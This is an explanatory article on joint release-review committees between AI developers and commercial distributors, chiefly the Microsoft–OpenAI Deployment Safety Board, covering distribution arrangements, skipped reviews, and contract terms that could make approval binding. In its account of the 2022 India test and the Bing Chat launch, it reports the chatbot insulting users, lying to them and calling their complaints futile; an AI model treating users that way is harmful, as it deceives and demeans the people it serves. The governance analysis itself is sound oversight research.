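# Joint Deployment Review Bodies Between AI Developers and Their Commercial Partners

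## Developers, distributors and the release decision

A joint review body is a committee of members from two companies that decides whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model. One company, the developer, trains the model. The other, the distributor, is a commercial partner that offers the model to its own customers or builds it into its own products. The best-documented example is the Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

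Developers make many of their sales through distributors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made almost half of its 2025 sales through the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which cites the company's draft share prospectus. (A cloud business rents out computing power over the internet and sells software that runs on it.) Once a second company can offer a model to the public, a developer's decision to withhold it may not keep it off the market. Similarly, if a distributor judges a model unsafe and declines to sell it, customers can still buy it from the developer. How much a joint decision achieves depends first on which company runs the model.

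### Three distribution arrangements

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. People can copy the weights like any other files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. HKU SPACE's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, a repost of an Amazon tutorial, describes a routine case in which one team trains a model and a second team needs to fetch the weights from the first team's storage to host it.

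Developers reach customers through partners in three main ways.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can release it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run | The developer | The developer | The developer; the distributor can close only its own sales channel |
| Cloud-hosted | The cloud company | The cloud company, once it has the weights | The cloud company |
| Licensed copy | The licensee | The licensee, inside its own products | The licensee |

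Amazon sells Claude in both of the first two ways, which makes them easy to compare. *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic's guide for customers, describes the developer-run version. The customer signs in and pays through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, while Anthropic operates the model, sets the usage limits and handles the customer's data. New models usually appear there on the same day as on Anthropic's own service. AWS supplies the sign-in system, the billing and the underlying computers, so it could presumably cut its customers off, but it cannot release a model that Anthropic is holding back.

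The cloud-hosted version is Amazon Bedrock, a service on which AWS runs models from many developers. Features arrive on Bedrock's schedule. AWS keeps a separate account for each developer's models, and developers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only where Anthropic operates the service; Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude set their own. AWS tells Bedrock customers that only its own dates apply and that a developer's may differ. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists a shutdown date of August 23, 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

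These timetables are good evidence of who turns a model off, but they cover the routine retirement of old models, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency. AWS's notice terms for at least one OpenAI model do include exceptions for safety or compliance.

A developer in this position keeps strong leverage because it can refuse to hand over the weights until the cloud company accepts its conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers make human review of customers' prompts a condition of access to their models, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS stores the prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. If a customer's settings forbid this, Bedrock rejects the request and returns an error. Anthropic can thus influence how people use its models on computers it cannot access, but it had to secure this influence by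 making review a condition of using them.

In the third arrangement, the partner receives rights to the model itself and builds its own products on it. Microsoft is the leading example. In February 2026, a joint statement by the two companies described Microsoft's licence and access to intellectual property across OpenAI's models and products (OpenAI, 2026). They amended the deal two months later, and Microsoft announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026) that the licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. A licensee that holds the weights can release a product under its own name on its own date. A developer that objects can turn to its contract and the courts, but it has no technical means of stopping the release.

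A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense illustrates how little control a developer keeps after delivering a model. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, Anthropic cannot see how they run and has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, since the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military operations. The Pentagon is a customer, not a distributor, but a developer is in the same technical position when a licensee holds a copy of its model. This implies that a joint review body has to act before the weights are handed over or depend on the holder to obey.

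### Why the two companies' interests differ

Both companies gain from a successful release, but the revenue split gives the developer the stronger reason to hurry. Microsoft receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenues, according to Heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. If a safety delay cost OpenAI $100 million in sales, Microsoft would lose $20 million in revenue share and OpenAI would lose the other $80 million, before either company's costs. The April 2026 amendment also capped the total of these payments, so a delay might eventually cost Microsoft no revenue share. Similarly, when Amazon or Google sells Claude, about 16 cents of each dollar goes to the cloud company, according to a Reuters estimate relayed by 龙.

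The distributor has other money at stake, however. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial dealings with OpenAI, including revenue share, in the year to June 2026, according to the annual report figure cited in Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). By October, quarterly revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, or nearly 11% of Microsoft's total, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), which adds that OpenAI plans to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI. A distributor with this much money tied to one developer would not lightly vote to block that developer's flagship model.

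Distributors that compete with a developer also have a reason to favor delaying its releases. Microsoft's revised deal with OpenAI leaves it free to compete directly with OpenAI (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell its models, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing power and which products they promote. A release committee would show them much more, including test results for a model that nobody outside the developer has used. If a rival distributor then votes for delay, the developer cannot easily tell whether it is being cautious or trying to hold back a competitor.

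Concern for reputation divides the companies less predictably. The model carries the developer's name, but most people use it through a product that carries the distributor's. A developer may also have made public promises about safety that its partner never made. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' profit against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are ordinary business corporations. It is open to doubt how much this legal difference matters in practice. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

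A customer who suffers harm will usually turn first to the company that sold the service, and the developer and its partner then look to their contract to see who pays. Each company's exposure to liability varies with the arrangement, even when the same model is offered in the same cloud. Customers of the developer-run Claude service accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, and Anthropic is the data processor, meaning it handles their data on their behalf. On Bedrock, AWS is the data processor. Anthropic directs organisations in regulated industries to Bedrock if they need certain government security standards or health-privacy safeguards. AWS may therefore have to answer to the customers with the least tolerance for a faulty model, and could reasonably want stricter tests than Anthropic does.

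The last difference is in knowledge, and it is the best argument for deciding jointly. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what earlier versions did. A distributor knows who is buying the product and what they use it for. On Bedrock this division is nearly complete, because AWS can review what customers ask Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic does not receive the prompts. If a customer were using the model to prepare a cyberattack, AWS's reviewers might notice, but Anthropic's staff would have no prompts to review. Closing such gaps also costs money. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention rules among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

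### Agreeing on a procedure

A contract for a long partnership cannot settle these differences by listing the models that the distributor may sell and the tests that each must pass. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and so covers models that nobody has yet designed. Developers also release new models quickly, and Anthropic's developer-run service on AWS alone offers fifteen versions of Claude. A clause that forbids release above a given score on a named test works only while the test measures the danger that matters. The next model may be dangerous in a way that the test never covered, or may score high but be harmless because of new safeguards.

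Scholars call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each side must do in every possible situation. In *Contracting for Innovation*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) studied how companies that develop new technology together cope with this. They start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome and so price it or insure against it, and uncertainty, where they cannot. They argue that companies that cannot describe the future product write a contract that creates a governance process, which sets the terms as the work goes along. A joint review body fits this description well because the companies cannot agree in advance on which models are safe, but they can agree on who will meet, what evidence the members will see and how they will decide.

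The contracts that Gilson and colleagues describe have a drawback for anyone who wants binding decisions, because their formal process governs the exchange of information and need not oblige anyone to buy or sell. Switching costs are the main restraint on the parties, since each company invests in learning what the other can do and would have to start again with a new partner. *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, a later article on the same theory, describes the formal contract as governing the collaboration only indirectly, by setting up information sharing rather than specifying what each side must do.

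That may be enough for designing a tractor part, where a quarrel wastes both companies' time and money. It seems inadequate for a release decision, because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the partnership. Switching partners is also becoming easier in the most important AI partnership, between OpenAI and Microsoft. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to offer its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. If each company can more easily do without the other, the partnership has to rely more on its written terms.

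### The comparison with biotech

Drug companies have faced this problem for much longer. Under an alliance contract, two independent companies develop or sell a product together without merging. *Stop, Collaborate and Listen (to Four Things About Collaboration Agreements)*, by the American law firm AGG, describes the usual pattern. One company runs the clinical trials and obtains marketing approval, and its partner manufactures and sells the product under licence, paying royalties on sales and lump sums when the product reaches agreed milestones. Because the companies often sign years before anyone knows whether the drug works, they appoint joint committees, which AGG likens to "mini boards of directors" with a narrow brief. The joint steering committee oversees the alliance as a whole. One of the three contracts that Gilson and colleagues examine in detail is a drug alliance between the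 large manufacturer Warner-Lambert and the smaller biotech company Ligand.

In a biotech partnership, as in an AI one, an inventor and a seller share decisions about a product that can injure people. The inventor understands the product better, the seller understands the market better, and both lose money for every month they wait. Biotech companies have also fought over these contracts often enough to leave a public record of which clauses held. The plainest difference is that the biotech inventor is small, whereas Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account. A drug also needs a regulator's approval before anyone may sell it, while an AI model can usually go on sale as soon as the companies agree. A joint review body may therefore be the last check on an AI model, whereas a biotech committee is one of several checks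 on a drug.

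## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most public information about the DSB's design comes from a few paragraphs that Microsoft (2023) wrote for the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. Most of what is publicly known about how it performed came out in two disputes. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within a week agreed to reinstate him. In 2024, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competing developer, sued the company, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

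Neither kind of evidence is neutral. Microsoft was describing its own conduct to a government. Several of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and Musk could benefit from hindering a competitor, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out. However, the witnesses testified under oath, and Microsoft has reportedly admitted the main fact of the most serious episode.

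### How the board worked

Microsoft and OpenAI together defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means a later use of the model in a product. One advantage of defining the thresholds jointly was that neither company could decide alone which models were powerful enough to need scrutiny.

Teams from both companies then prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building advanced models. Where the companies thought it appropriate, they included outside evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered "model capability discovery", an attempt to find out what the model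 can do. Developers often learn of a large model's abilities only through tests, so a board that looked only at known risks could miss the most important ones.

Microsoft then reviewed the model again by itself, this time inside a finished product, where its engineers could add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI tested the underlying model together, and a team of specialists then tested the chatbot in many rounds before a limited preview. Microsoft also filtered harmful text, linked answers to their sources and released the product in stages.

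OpenAI took part in judging the model, but Microsoft "independently" managed the review of the product, which came last. A model that behaves well in general tests can still behave badly in a particular product, for example because the product allows much longer conversations than the testers tried. By Microsoft's description, OpenAI had no formal part in the review most likely to catch such a problem.

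| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which models need a review? | Those that reach a jointly defined capability threshold; the thresholds are not public |
| When? | Before first release or downstream deployment |
| What do the members see? | Documents from both companies' teams |
| Who are the members? | Unknown |
| How do they vote, and who breaks a tie? | Unknown |
| What happens to a company that skips a review or ignores its result? | Unknown |
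| Who reviews the finished product? | Microsoft alone |

Too little about the board's rules is public to tell whether it could stop a release. Microsoft's description of the board uses the word "review" throughout and never mentions approval or a veto. A company that is only required to submit a model for review could be told that the model is dangerous and still release it without breaking that requirement. People who worked at OpenAI, and the journalists who interviewed them, use stronger words such as "approval" and "clearance". Perhaps everyone involved assumed that a model needed a favorable review, but that assumption would be of little use if the companies disagreed. If each company had three members and they split along company lines, the outcome would depend on the unpublished rules.

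Microsoft reported using the process on several advanced models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It did not report the outcome of any review, so there is no public example of the board delaying a model or attaching conditions to its release. That could mean the companies fixed every problem beforehand, or that the board never objected to a release.

### The test in India

The accounts of what went wrong describe different kinds of failure. In some cases, the rules seem to have been unclear about whether a model needed a review. In others, the people who should have acted did not know what was happening, or a company could bypass the board without consequences. These failures need different remedies, since clearer rules do little to restrain a company that is willing to break them.

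The first known episode dates from 2022, when Microsoft tested a Bing chatbot on members of the public in India. On November 23 a user, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, was "misbehaving", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023). The chatbot's messages to Gupta included "You are irrelevant and doomed", Fortune (2023) reports. When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the attempt "futile and desperate". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor found that the customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product the users were discussing.

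At the time, this looked like an ordinary product fault. When the complaint resurfaced in February 2023, Microsoft said that its tests in India had used "earlier models". The allegation of a skipped safety review became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He added that after the board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

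*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft later confirmed the allegation. The article summarizes an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews. A month later, Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave the same account in court. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. The central fact seems secure, since Microsoft's admission went against its own interest and is therefore strong evidence.

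The surrounding details are less certain. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but that OpenAI's leaders did not know about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from staff who did not tell their superiors, or if the leaders knew of the proposal but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. OpenAI's internal reporting would be at fault in the first case, and Microsoft would be at fault in the second for concealing the test from its partner.

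OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by accident. *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes The New Yorker's account, in which an employee took director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach." Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

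Microsoft did not bring the test to the joint board beforehand, and Altman did not tell the directors about it afterwards. Users' complaints do not seem to have reached the Microsoft executives in charge. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said in February 2023 that he had not known that early testers were having this sort of problem.

It is harder to say whether the rules were at fault. The employee's word "breach" suggests that people at OpenAI thought a review was required. Microsoft's later description, which mentions a first release or downstream deployment, also seems to cover a live test on the public. But Microsoft published that description about a year after the test, and the wording in force in 2022 is unknown. Microsoft could have argued that a small trial of an unfinished model gathered evidence for a review and did not count as a release.

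That argument has some merit, because a limited trial can reveal faults that laboratory testers miss, but it would be more persuasive if someone had passed the results to the reviewers. Mowshowitz also argues that the test did permanent damage by putting the idea of Sydney into the text on which later models train. The much larger publicity around the American launch probably contributed more to that, but withdrawing a model still does not undo every effect of releasing it.

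Enforcement was the clearest failure. Microsoft held the model, so the review requirement depended on Microsoft's willingness to comply. There is no public sign that Microsoft was penalized, lost access to any model or had to suspend the chatbot. Three months after the complaint, Microsoft launched the chatbot to a much wider audience.

### What the directors were told about GPT-4

OpenAI's directors had another reason to doubt what they were told about the joint board. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specializes in AI policy, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. A lawyer in Musk's case later showed the article, as an exhibit, to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and former director. Sutskever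 did not know the article, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, so the exchange neither confirms nor undermines Hagey's report.

If the report is right, the joint board did its work in this case. It had reviewed the additions, or at least had a record of which ones it had approved, and Toner could check that record. The failure was in how its decisions reached OpenAI's directors. They relied on the chief executive, who was also the person most responsible for releasing products, to tell them what the reviewers had decided. If the joint board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, Toner would not have needed to ask.

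A check like Toner's is also limited, because a director can verify that reviewers approved a feature without learning whether they examined it competently. Lopatto (2026), who covered the case for The Verge, reports that in a deposition Musk's lawyers played at the trial, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her description implies that the early reviews, probably including GPT-4's, were fairly improvised. In 2022 nobody had much experience of testing models of this kind, so reviewers could have followed the procedure properly and still given approval on weak grounds.

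### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited number of users in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the dangers of releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 too early, The Wall Street Journal reported that June in an article summarized by The Verge. OpenAI's team reportedly said reducing the number of inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, and within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, lied to them or sulked.

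Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, welcomed the discussion and said these were things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but Microsoft did not need a lab to discover them, because Gupta had posted the same kind of exchange on its own forum in November. Windows Central's editor, Daniel Rubino, concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behavior or negligent in releasing it. Parakhin's remark suggests ignorance, which is itself a serious fault in a company running a safety review.

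Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, since the worst behavior came late in long ones. Eight months later, in its account for the British government, Microsoft listed this limit among the steps it had taken to manage Bing Chat's risks, but did not mention that it had imposed the limit only after the public found the problem. Someone who read only that account would think the product review had worked better than it did.

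Unlike the test in India, the launch may not have broken any rule. The joint board reviewed GPT-4, and Microsoft's spokesman told The New York Times in 2024 that "a predecessor" of the board had approved the technology before its release in early 2023. That statement calls for some caution, because it came with the denial about India that Microsoft reportedly had to withdraw. The reference to a predecessor also fits poorly with Microsoft's earlier claim that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. A looser arrangement may have existed in 2021 and become a formal board later, which would also help explain some of the early confusion about what needed approval.

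Another uncertainty concerns the version of the model. Bing Chat ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI had trained on human feedback, according to *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post about how little the companies disclose. In such training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers those people prefer, which usually makes it better behaved. If the post is right, an approval of "GPT-4" would have been little evidence that Bing Chat was safe unless the reviewers had looked at the exact version Microsoft was using.

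It is not known whether OpenAI's staff raised their concerns in the joint board or directly with their counterparts at Microsoft. If they used the board, it was in effect advisory, because their concerns did not prevent the launch. If they bypassed it, they may have thought that it was the wrong place to raise them or that it would make no difference. Either way, OpenAI believed that the product was not ready, and Microsoft released it. OpenAI had the information it needed, but apparently it either had no right to make Microsoft wait or chose not to use one.

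### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In the later dispute, the doubts were about OpenAI's own conduct. In November 2023, the company announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. According to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman had told her before the announcement that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman's statement was false (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

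Sutskever had already raised the matter with the independent directors in a 52-page memo, written in autumn 2023, that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Under questioning in October 2025, Sutskever conceded that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and realized in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

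Sutskever's memo therefore cannot count as independent confirmation of Murati's testimony. Murati's evidence is better because she took part in both conversations, but it concerns only what Altman told her about the lawyers' opinion, and she described her criticism of him as "completely management related". She could be right about what Altman told her whether or not the model was later reviewed.

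Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. This principle is reasonable because a company that skips a review and gets lucky learns nothing about whether its next model is safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true and had no independent knowledge of what had happened.

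Altman rejected Musk's main accusation, that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His denial does not settle the narrower question about GPT-4 Turbo. Several witnesses told the court that they could not rely on Altman's word, and McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what he told them. Their distrust makes Murati's account more plausible, but it is not evidence of what the joint board did with GPT-4 Turbo.

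The episode points to a weakness in the rules even on the reading most favorable to OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a model needed a review if it reached a capability threshold. A cheaper version of a model that had already passed might not reach a new one, so someone could have argued in good faith that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt. But that argument seems to have taken place entirely within OpenAI, between its chief executive, its chief technology officer and its lawyers. If one company can decide alone that a release falls outside the rules, it can keep the joint board from considering it.

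It is unknown whether Microsoft's members of the board had a view on GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism's *Under Oath* describes the DSB as an internal safety board, and other reports call it OpenAI's, which obscures the fact that Microsoft was supposed to share in its decisions. Microsoft's lawyers did not emphasize the partnership either. When questioning witnesses, they would ask whether Microsoft had been present at the events in question, a habit that Lopatto found increasingly funny. This was a sensible defense, although a joint board is supposed to ensure that the other company is present.

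Murati solved the problem by asking Kwon what he had said, which worked because she was senior enough to ask and suspicious enough to check. A written ruling from the lawyers, copied to Microsoft, would have left little room for conflicting accounts of their advice. Careful drafting can define which changes require a new review, but someone other than the company in a hurry to deploy still needs to decide whether a change meets that definition.

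### Whether the board still operates

It is unclear whether the board still exists in the form Microsoft described. In October 2023, Microsoft wrote that it expected the process to change over time, and promised an annual transparency report on how its governance systems were working and developing. Such a report could still leave out how often a joint board met and what it decided.

OpenAI has meanwhile set up its own safety bodies. In September 2024, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter and would oversee safety measures for developing and deploying models. In a statement for the Paris AI summit five months later, OpenAI (2025) also described a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, which assesses risks and makes recommendations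 to OpenAI's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases.

These bodies would deal with some of the failures of 2022 and 2023. A committee of directors that oversees releases has less need to rely on the chief executive's version of what a safety board approved, and should not have to learn of a breach from an employee on the way out of a meeting. These bodies would do much less to restrain Microsoft, because a committee of OpenAI's directors can give orders to OpenAI's staff but has no authority over a partner that holds the model and wants to test it on the public. To restrain such a partner, OpenAI would need a right against Microsoft, exercised either through a joint board or by itself.

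A board of only Microsoft and OpenAI also no longer fits the companies' commercial relationship. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, so a decision by the two would not by itself bind Amazon or any other distributor. Any distributor that holds the weights could start a test like the one in India, and the board would have no standing to object.

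## What it takes for a decision to bind both companies

A decision binds a company if ignoring it would mean losing a legal right, paying a penalty or running into a technical barrier. Its force comes from the contract or technical arrangement behind it, not from the committee's name or the seniority of its members. The Deployment Safety Board may never have made a binding decision, since Microsoft apparently lost nothing by bypassing it in India.

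### Forms of binding force

| Form | What it requires of a company | What happens if the company releases anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duty to consult | Asking for the partner's view first | The partner can complain that nobody asked, but the release is allowed |
| Consent right | Getting the partner's agreement | Depends on whether a promise, a licence condition or technical control backs the right |
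| Promise not to release | Holding the model back | The partner can sue for breach of contract |
| Licence condition | Meeting a requirement before it has any right to use the model | The release can be unlicensed use of the partner's property |
| Technical control | Nothing, because the company lacks the weights or a key to them | It cannot release until someone supplies them |

Existing contracts between developers and cloud companies contain several of these. The best survey is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer regulator. It examines the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships, using confidential documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. The published version blacks out many details.

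At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft obtained a right to take part in "major decisions" by OpenAI that affected its commercial use of the technology. A company with such a right will probably hear about a release in time to argue against it, but its partner can still go ahead. The cloud company also holds these rights over the developer, whereas the test in India called for the developer to hold rights over the cloud company.

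Microsoft has also held consent rights, but over corporate deals rather than models. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had effective approval rights over OpenAI's major corporate transactions and had never rejected a request. It is hard to tell how much this veto constrained OpenAI, because OpenAI may have dropped proposals it expected Microsoft to refuse, or Microsoft may have approved whatever it received.

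Some contracts also stop a developer from releasing a model, but for commercial reasons. FTC staff found that at least one developer could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. In 2019, Microsoft received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialize one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not open-source the model during that year, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. These companies can evidently write terms that stop a release when revenue depends on it. A rule that a model must launch everywhere at once may even make caution harder, since the developer cannot first try the model on a small group of its own customers.

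### Conditions and promises

A contract could make the committee's approval necessary in either of two ways:

- "The distributor shall not release a model until the committee has approved it."
- "The distributor's right to use a model begins when the committee approves it."

A promise by the distributor and a condition in its licence can require the same behavior, but they leave the developer in very different positions if the distributor releases a model early.

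When a distributor breaks a promise, its licence normally continues and the developer can sue for breach of contract. The usual remedy is money to cover the developer's own loss. This remedy works poorly for safety decisions because an early release might cost the developer very little, or even earn it revenue, while other people suffer most of the harm. A court can order a company to keep its promise, but US courts generally do so only if money would be inadequate.

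If approval was a condition of the license, a distributor that released the model without approval had no right to use it. The release can then infringe the developer's intellectual property, much as if a stranger had copied and sold the files. The developer can ask a court to stop the use and, under US copyright law, can claim the distributor's profits from it. A claim to profits reduces the reward for releasing early even when the developer has lost nothing.

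Even experienced companies can sign a licence that depends on technical tests without making clear what follows from failing them, as Sun Microsystems and Microsoft did in the 1990s. Sun licensed its Java programming language to Microsoft on terms that required Microsoft's versions to stay compatible with Sun's. Sun later sued, alleging that Microsoft was shipping incompatible versions. In *Sun Microsystems v. Microsoft* (1999), a federal appeals court held that Sun first had to show that the compatibility terms limited the licence and were not just separate promises. The trial court then decided that they were separate promises. Sun still won an order against Microsoft, but it had to rely on unfair competition law.

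Breaking a term labelled a condition infringes copyright only if the breach involves an act that copyright controls, such as copying or distributing the work. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the same appeals court held that players who used a program to play an online game for them, which the game's terms prohibited, had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright. A company that hosts a model copies its weights onto servers, so a condition on that copying has a fair chance of meeting this test. A condition that the distributor must first send a report to the committee is less likely to meet it.

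Copyright may not protect model weights at all, because US copyright law protects the work of human authors and an automated process produces the weights. A developer might have to rely instead on trade secret law, which protects valuable confidential information against unauthorized use, but only while it stays secret. A careful contract would therefore make approval a condition of any use of the weights, whichever law protects them, and include the partner's promise to obtain approval in case the condition is unenforceable.

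### The Microsoft–OpenAI licence

The full Microsoft–OpenAI contract is not public. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of revised terms that October, and the companies announced an amendment in April 2026. Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
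|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| "Appropriate safety guardrails" | Apply to models developed after AGI | Not mentioned |
| Research methods, including models for internal use or research only | Microsoft has rights until 2030, or until AGI if experts verify it sooner | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Limits on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
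| Sales through other clouds | Restricted; most access for software developers exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |

The phrase about guardrails is the only part of either announcement that directly addresses the safety of the licensed models. It could equally mean that Microsoft has no right to a post-AGI model until the guardrails are in place, that Microsoft promises to add them, or that the companies plan to agree on something later. The summary does not identify who judges whether the guardrails are appropriate. They also seem to apply only to models developed after AGI, which would exclude every model the companies have disputed so far.

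A term missing from the April announcement may still be in force, since the amendment may have left parts of the earlier contract unchanged. But the guardrails are tied to AGI, and other terms tied to AGI have been removed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the new statement that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. If AGI no longer has any effect under the contract, it is unclear when the guardrails would apply.

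OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure is a sales term, but it might also give Microsoft some power to delay a release over safety concerns. The promise has an exception if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to host a product. If Microsoft could host it but refused because it thought the product was dangerous, OpenAI might have to wait. The companies probably did not intend this, and the exact words of a press release are weak evidence of a contract's wording.

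Even less is public about Anthropic's distribution terms. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it published 33 exhibits, including five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists no contract for distributing Claude among the exhibits. Investors can therefore read part of what Amazon and Google pay Anthropic for, but not what either company could do if Anthropic asked it to withdraw a model.

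### Four premises

The argument for what a binding decision needs has four premises:

1. The decision covers the act that the company wants to carry out.
2. It reaches the affiliates and customers that could carry out the act instead.
3. The other company can discover a breach.
4. A breach has a consequence that the other company will apply.

If any of these premises is false, a company can get what it wants and lose nothing, so the decision does not bind it. Technical control is a partial exception, because a distributor without the weights cannot release the model even if nobody is watching it or willing to sue. The premises matter most once the distributor has a copy of the weights.

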